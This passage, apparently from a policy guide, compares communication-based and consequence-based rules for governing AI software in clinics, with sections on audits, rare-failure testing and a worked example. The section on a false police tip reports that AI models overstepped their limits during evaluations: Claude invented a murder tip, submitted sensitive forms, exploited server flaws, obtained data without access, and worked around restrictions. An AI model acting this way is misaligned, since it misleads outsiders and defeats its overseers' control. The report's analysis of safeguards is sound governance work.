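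Passive tools rarely affect clinical decisions. Above that level, the share of skills that do changes little and doesn't rise steadily. The strongest label, "drives" decisions, applies to 56 skills. Restricting only the most autonomous software would miss 43 of them, which are at levels 2 and 3, where the agent only assists or completes a limited digital task.

General technical risk, which covers things like access to private data, payments and destructive commands, is an even weaker guide. The model labelled 177 skills safe, 103 a privacy risk, 269 a moderate risk and only eight critical. So at least 299 of the 307 skills that influence or drive clinical decisions have a technical rating below critical. Even a skill that only produces text, and so can't delete a database, can persuade a patient not to see a doctor.

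Function doesn't settle the matter either. Xu and colleagues assign 264 skills to stages of patient care, such as screening and treatment, and 293 to health system operations, which include billing, coordination and research. Because 307 skills influence or drive clinical decisions, at least 43 of those must be system operations skills, and the true number could be much higher. This resembles the table's problem with office work, though about half of the system operations skills are for research, which neither scheme was designed for.

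The only skill at level 5 is an emergency tool that can record, share the user's location and call for help when the user may be unable to respond. It combines the highest autonomy with the highest clinical impact, so both schemes would normally require a person's approval, but an unconscious user can't give it. An assessment of consequences can allow for this if it includes the harm of doing nothing, whereas a category rule would need a written exception.

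These labels describe what developers wrote, not what happened to patients. A model assigned them all, five contributors wrote a third of the skills, and the most popular healthcare skill had only 230 installations. The study is good evidence that the labels measure different things, but it can't show how much harm any of them predicts. It also found that only 163 of the 557 skills stated any limits on their use, so a clinic that installs one will usually have to set limits itself.

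### Risk and reversibility in actual use

Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions is more reassuring. The vast majority were low-risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way.

The figure for human involvement is an upper limit, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when there are more steps, so people may check complex tasks the least, even though mistakes in them are the hardest to spot.

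Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so readers can learn little about clinics or law offices from the averages. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in this sample. Anthropic warns that averages can hide the riskiest uses, and it left out types of action that only a few customers performed.

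Agents are also doing more than reading and analysing. Stein tracked 177,436 tools that let agents use other software, and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them supported medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

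The two studies disagree about how serious some actions are. Anthropic's model gave cryptocurrency trades an average risk of 2.2 out of 10, with an autonomy score of 7.7. Stein treats cryptocurrency transfers as high-stakes because they can cause immediate, irreversible losses. The gap may arise partly because some trades in Anthropic's data were simulated and partly because the methods differ. Stein rates a tool by how much decisions matter in the occupation it supports, which puts a tool for grading students in bulk in the low-stakes group, although the EU's AI Act lists education among its high-risk areas. Anyone adopting a ready-made severity scale should first try it on a few familiar tasks.

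### The cost of complying

A communication-based scheme takes little work to adopt. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, therapists have to read the definitions, decide which category a task belongs to, and sometimes obtain consent, but they don't have to file an assessment or register their software. Most of the extra work comes later, when staff have to do or approve harmless tasks that the software could have done alone.

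Consequence-based schemes take more work at the start. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to complete its questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, preferably with a team from several disciplines. Departments must also consult their lawyers, provide the results in English and French, and review the answers on a regular schedule.

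Which scheme takes less staff time depends largely on the number of questions. Suppose each of the two rounds takes 20 hours of staff time. If the assessment let the software answer alone, the service centre that spends 33 hours a day approving router answers would make up those 40 hours on the second day. A small clinic that gets five questions a week about urine samples, and spends two minutes on each, would need more than four years to make them up. The clinic would do better to follow a category rule and accept some over-restriction.

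### Whether people can predict the answer

People who have to classify software by risk often find it difficult. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company an online questionnaire that led them through the EU AI Act's risk levels. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. The researchers watched the other 11 classify real projects and saw several misunderstand a term and put their system in the wrong class. Half of those in this group who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the questionnaire by themselves.

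One of the hardest questions was whether another EU product law required an outside assessment. This difficulty comes from how the AI Act refers to other laws, so a clinic's own severity scale wouldn't have it. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also finds that the Act leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to companies, which must use criteria that are often abstract.

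The participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study were also unsure what counted as "direct interaction with natural persons". That phrase could plausibly include or exclude an email that software drafts and an employee sends. The study didn't compare the two kinds of scheme, so it can't show which is more predictable. Categories probably have an advantage when the product has one clear purpose, but lose much of it when the product does several things.

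Worked examples may help with both schemes. When participants wanted help, they mostly looked up definitions and worked examples, and they found the text of the law least useful. A rule that comes with 20 classified tasks from the organisation's own work would probably be easier to apply than one with longer definitions.

### Enforcement

An inspector can often check a communication-based rule by reading the software's messages. Checking a consequence-based rule requires knowing how often the software is wrong, who notices the errors and what happens to the people affected. Much of that information exists only if the organisation collects it.

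Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments among the systems in Canada's register. They also cite a study that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated government tools. Some of those tools would not have needed an assessment, so the figure overstates any failure to comply. Even so, an outsider who wanted to challenge a rating would usually have no public assessment to read.

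New York City has had similar trouble with Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its reviews of compliance were inaccurate. Neither example involves a communication-based rule, so they don't show that such rules work better in practice. Regulators would also miss therapy chatbots that break a communication-based rule if they never asked to see the messages.

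### Room for gaming

A company can get around a communication-based rule by changing how it describes its product. It can call therapy self-help, or call a medical decision administrative work, as Utah's AI office did with prescription renewals. This tends to leave evidence, because the company has to use the new description publicly, and a regulator can compare it with what the software does.

Under a consequence-based scheme, a company can change the estimates instead. In the clinic's calculation, lowering the severity of a misjudged letter from 100 to 10 would make sorting referrals look safer than sending reminders. Nobody outside the clinic would see the change, and it would be hard to prove that 10 was dishonest.

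A company may also decide that the rule doesn't apply to it. Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely judge this for themselves. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 the required notices. Gerchick (2025) found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies as of November 2024. An outsider can't tell whether the rest broke the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs didn't influence decisions enough to be covered.

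Employers also had a reason to stay silent. Consumer Reports quotes researchers who say a company's lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing an audit that could support a discrimination lawsuit. A clinic that has to publish its error rates could face the same choice. Requiring every organisation, including those that believe they are exempt, to file a short statement would at least make them give a reason that somebody could check.

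## Writing and auditing a rule that uses both

An organisation doesn't have to use one scheme for everything. It can use communication categories for the few contacts that it wants people to handle whatever the risk, and judge every other task by its consequences. Writing such a rule takes five steps:

1. List the tasks by what people do with the outputs. If doctors read a summary before appointments and managers also use it to choose whom to screen, those are two tasks.
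2. Name the contacts that only a person may handle.
3. Score the remaining tasks by how bad an error would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone would notice it in time.
4. Give each task a level of autonomy and a form of human review, and name the reviewer.
5. Write down which events require a new assessment.

The first step may take the longest, because managers know why they bought the software but not always how staff use it. It helps to ask the people who receive each output what they would do differently if the output were wrong. A receptionist who books straight from a ranked list will give a different answer from one who only files it.

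The list of reserved contacts should be short, and each entry needs a reason other than the software's error rate, which the third step already covers. A clinic might reserve therapy and telling a patient about a serious diagnosis, because patients value having a person there. A law office might reserve advice on whether to settle. Contacts that the law bars software from handling belong on the list too. In Illinois, for example, a therapist can't let software counsel clients, even if the risk score is low. Each entry should specify whether a person must write the words or may approve a draft. The list also needs an exception for emergencies, so that the software can still send a crisis message that clinicians wrote in advance.

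Three levels of severity are probably enough, because a finer scale gives assessors more to disagree about. The score should be based on the worst plausible harm, not an average, so that a task's harmless features don't lower it.

| Severity of an error | Would someone notice in time? | What the software may do | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes or no | Act alone | A regular sample |
| Medium | Yes | Act alone within fixed limits | A larger, more frequent sample |
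| Medium | No | Prepare the output | A person approves each one |
| High | Yes or no | Prepare the output | A qualified person checks each one against its source |

The likelihood of error matters most for tasks of medium severity. If the error rate is high or nobody has measured it, a person should approve each output, even if someone would probably notice a mistake. On this scale, the clinic's reminders can go out without approval. Someone has to open each referral letter before accepting its place in the queue, because reviewers miss many errors even with the original in front of them.

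### When to assess a task again

Three kinds of change should require a new assessment:

- A new feature, including a new version of the underlying model. The clinic's contract should require the vendor to announce these and to leave new features switched off until the clinic accepts them.
- A new group of users. Software that works well for adults may do badly with children, or with patients who speak through an interpreter.
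- A new use of an output. Whoever wants it has to ask for the assessment, because the vendor won't know about it.

The rule should also specify what happens to a new use during its assessment. If the use continues, staff will come to depend on it, and the assessor will find it hard to refuse. The safer default is to keep the old arrangement until a named person approves the new one. A yearly review can catch changes that nobody reported.

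### Instructions and permissions

An organisation can keep software within a category by instructing it or by limiting what it can do. An instruction might tell the clinic's reminder tool never to change an appointment. The tool can still change one if it misreads the instruction or meets a case the instruction doesn't cover. If its account on the booking system can only read appointments, the same mistake produces an error message and leaves the appointment unchanged.

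The clinic could give the reminder tool access to names, times and phone numbers but not to medical notes. The tool would send only approved templates, only to the number on file, and would have no web browser. The clinic could set these limits without predicting how the tool might go wrong.

Permissions are less effective at limiting what software says. Software that can send free text to a patient can send medical advice as easily as directions to the car park, since both use the same tool. The clinic would have to limit the tool to templates, have a person approve its messages, or add a separate check like the guardrail in Google's g-AMIE. Such a check can also cover actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task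 and alerts a person. But a classifier can fail to recognise a dangerous action, so it is a weaker safeguard than removing a tool the software doesn't need.

### A false tip to the police

Some recent incidents at Anthropic show how internal work can reach outsiders when software has more access than it needs. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it had to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it opened a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

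The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything that could cause damage, but they "did not rule out form submissions", as Anthropic put it. Whoever wrote them had presumably not thought of a form where a few invented sentences could mislead a murder investigation. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure, in which an agent that operates a computer does something unsafe although the user's request was harmless. A longer list of prohibitions would have helped with this form, but the next problem might involve something nobody had listed.

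A communication-based scheme would probably have classed the test as internal work, because its purpose was to evaluate a model and nobody meant to contact the police. A consequence-based scheme could also have missed the danger if the assessor had scored only the intended task without considering what the model could do with a live internet connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The company also found cases in which its models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or obtained data without the required payment or access. Some involved US government websites. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude generally submitted the forms when instructions were ambiguous,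 or when a faulty set-up kept it from using dummy forms.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A restriction that an agent can work around is little better than an instruction, so an organisation should enforce limits in systems the agent can't alter. It should also stop the task and alert someone after repeated failed attempts.

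The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The tests also gave the models far more freedom than a clinic would give a reminder tool, so the incidents can't show how often ordinary office software would do something similar.

Anthropic's response relied heavily on removing access. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moved some tests offline and put its internal agents on infrastructure with stronger containment. It also built software to detect and block unintended actions, and in testing this software stopped every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, and a new kind of unintended action would be a harder test.

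The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny relays a report that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it about nine days later, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. A rule that sets a deadline for telling the people affected also needs audits frequent enough to find incidents quickly.

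### What 300 clean conversations can show

Suppose a clinic's scheduling software has 20,000 conversations with patients in three months. The clinic wants to know how often the software gives medical advice, which counts as a leak. The staff first write a definition of a leak, with examples of what does and doesn't count. They then read 300 conversations chosen at random and find no leaks.

If the true share of conversations with leaks is p, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the general formula, with n as the size of the sample:

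Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 conversations the limit is 0.99%, or about 1%, which you can approximate by dividing 3 by the sample size. The software could therefore have leaked in up to 200 of the 20,000 conversations. It may well have leaked in none, but if the true rate were above 1%, a sample of 300 would contain a leak at least 95% of the time.

This assumes that the reviewers recognise every leak in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before relying on a result of zero. If the clinic's reviewers spot only 80% of leaks, the limit rises to 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. The clinic can estimate the share they spot by mixing known leaks into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are.

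| Audit result | Share of leaks reviewers spot | Upper limit | Leaks in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in 300 | 100% | About 1% | Up to 200 |
| None in 300 | 80% | About 1.25% | Up to 250 |
| One in 300 | 100% | About 1.6% | Up to about 315 |
| None in 3,000 | 100% | About 0.1% | Up to 20 |

At three minutes a conversation, reading 300 takes 15 hours and reading 3,000 takes 150. A clinic will usually learn more by spending some of that extra time on the conversations where a leak is most likely or would do the most harm. The same arithmetic applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug safety. If only 30 of the 300 conversations took place at night, finding no leaks among them gives an upper limit of about 10% on the nighttime leak rate. To learn more, the clinic would need a separate sample of night conversations.

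The limit also applies only to the conversations from which the staff drew the sample. Anthropic ran into this problem when it searched for cases where its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company found the missing set in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

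A clinic has far fewer records, but it could easily leave out those from the phone line or a second branch that uses the same software. Before sampling, staff should compare the number of conversations in the audit files with the number on the vendor's bill.

The audit should also cover the software as patients use it. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, recommends running reliability tests on the configuration that developers can deploy, because a vendor's benchmark may describe a different one. A clinic that has added its own instructions or connected the software to its records can't rely on the vendor's results for the standard version.

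### Tests for rare, severe leaks

Random sampling is a poor way to find a leak that happens once in ten thousand conversations. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a model that failed 8 times in 100,000 runs. If the clinic's software told patients to stop a vital medicine at that rate, it would do so once or twice in 20,000 conversations. A sample of 300 would have only about a 2% chance of including such a case. For a 95% chance, the clinic would need to read about 37,500 conversations, which is more than it has.

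*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that large-scale use can turn unlikely events into "eventual certainties". A single clinic might go for years without seeing the failure, while a vendor serving a thousand such clinics would probably cause it every day. The vendor is therefore better placed to look for the failure, and a clinic should ask what the vendor has found.

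*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method than reading at random, which repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the failure. The clinic can do something cruder by starting practice conversations close to the danger. For example, a patient might ask to move an appointment because a new tablet makes them dizzy, then ask whether to skip tonight's dose. Other tests could include ordinary faults, such as a booking page that won't load, since the Anthropic cases suggest software may behave differently when it can't finish a task.

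Fifty practice conversations of this kind can reveal a severe leak that a random sample would almost certainly miss. They can't show how often it happens to real patients, because the staff chose the conversations for their difficulty. One bad result should still be enough to restrict the software until someone fixes the cause. The staff should keep that conversation in the set and run it again after every update.

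### Warning signs in the logs

Between audits, somebody should look at the logs every week or two. Three patterns deserve attention:

- Escalations increase. If the scheduling software passed 2% of conversations to staff in March and 6% in June, patients may have started using it to report symptoms. An update may also have changed what it recognises. A sudden fall needs the same attention, because the software may have stopped passing on messages that it should.
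- Reviewers approve nearly everything. The time between opening and approving a draft helps to show whether anyone reads it, since four seconds isn't enough for a page of notes.
- People cite outputs in decisions they were not made for. A no-show score that the clinic bought for timing reminders might turn up in a letter removing a patient from its list.

The software's logs won't show the letter, so staff have to search the records of decisions, such as refusals, complaints and referrals, for mentions of the software or its scores. The search is easier if every output carries a label stating its approved use. People don't always name their sources, so an auditor should also ask a few of them how they reached a decision.

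None of these patterns proves that leakage has happened, but they can tell the clinic where to draw its next sample.

### A scribe that suggests follow-up appointments

Suppose the clinic's ambient scribe drafts consultation notes, and a clinician approves each one. The vendor announces an update that adds a suggested follow-up appointment, such as "review in six weeks", to the end of every note. Under the rule this is a new feature, even if staff see it as a small improvement to note-taking, so the clinic leaves it switched off and goes through the five steps.

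The first step is to find out what people would do with the suggestion. Receptionists would book from it, so it would determine when the clinic next sees the patient. If the doctor said "come back in six weeks" during the consultation, the scribe is only recording a decision. But if nobody mentioned a follow-up, the scribe is making its own recommendation, which is closer to triage. A British clinic should ask the vendor whether recommending follow-ups makes the product a medical device.

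The suggestion reaches only staff, so it isn't one of the reserved contacts. But the clinic decides that a clinician must tell a patient that no further appointment is necessary, because the patient may have questions. If the vendor later offers to send that message automatically, the clinic will decline.

An appointment that is too early wastes a slot, but one that is too late or missing could leave a patient with a suspicious lump unseen for months. Nobody is likely to notice a missing appointment, because nothing in the diary shows that it should be there. The clinic rates severity as high for the scribe's own suggestions, but medium for recorded intervals, because the clinician who said "six weeks" can check the number when approving the note.

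The scribe may therefore only prepare its own suggestions for a qualified person to check. The clinic asks clinicians to enter their own interval first, and the scribe then shows its suggestion only if the two differ. This takes a few seconds and prevents a tired doctor from simply accepting whatever appears. The scribe's account can't create or change bookings, and receptionists can't see its suggestions. The front desk receives only the interval the clinician confirms.

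The clinic also lists changes that would require another assessment, including connecting the scribe to the booking system, using it in the children's clinic, and letting managers use the suggestions to plan staffing. Managers might forecast how many patients will return and then press doctors to match the forecast, much as UnitedHealth's managers allegedly did with estimates of nursing home stays.

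After three months, the clinic audits 300 random consultations for leaks, meaning bookings based on the scribe's suggestion without a clinician's own decision. The staff compare each booking with the recording and the clinician's first entry. They also run practice consultations. In one, the doctor describes a worrying result but forgets to mention a follow-up. In another, the patient talks about a holiday in six weeks, but the doctor wants to see them in two weeks. The staff also check the logs for how often clinicians change their own follow-up interval to match the scribe's. If clinicians do so nearly every time, the scribe may be making the decision.

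### Costs, and a simpler rule for small organisations

The combined rule takes a good deal of staff time. Suppose a clinic has 20 tasks and two people each spend half an hour scoring every one, for a total of 20 hours. Each quarter, staff also spend 15 hours reading 300 conversations and five hours running 50 practice conversations at six minutes each. The first year therefore takes about 100 hours, not counting the time reviewers spend approving outputs. Useful features also stay off while staff assess them, and some vendors may not offer permissions as narrow as the clinic wants.

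A small organisation can avoid most of this by having a person approve almost everything. At two minutes each, approving 600 outputs takes 20 hours, as long as one quarterly audit. For a practice whose software produces fewer than about 200 outputs a month, approvals would therefore take less time than audits. The true break-even point is somewhat higher, because the combined rule also requires approval for some tasks.

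A practice with two therapists could manage with four sentences:

- The software may send appointment reminders and directions from fixed templates.
- It may draft anything else that the law allows, but a person reads each draft before sending or filing it.
- A person decides who gets an appointment first.
- New features and new uses wait until one of the owners has agreed to them.

This rule is based mostly on the type of communication, with an exception for the office work most likely to hurt someone. It restricts some harmless tasks, but that matters little in a business this small. The owners should still remove permissions the software doesn't need, since that may take only a few minutes in the settings. They could also plant an occasional error in each other's drafts.

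The simpler rule stops working when the owners no longer have time to read the drafts. If the practice grows to 1,000 outputs a month, approving them all would take 33 hours, and people would probably start to skim. The practice should then score its tasks by the consequences of an error and stop reviewing the harmless ones. A small organisation that handles dangerous tasks may need part of the fuller procedure sooner. A solo lawyer whose software calculates court deadlines should check every date against the court's order, even if there are only three a month.
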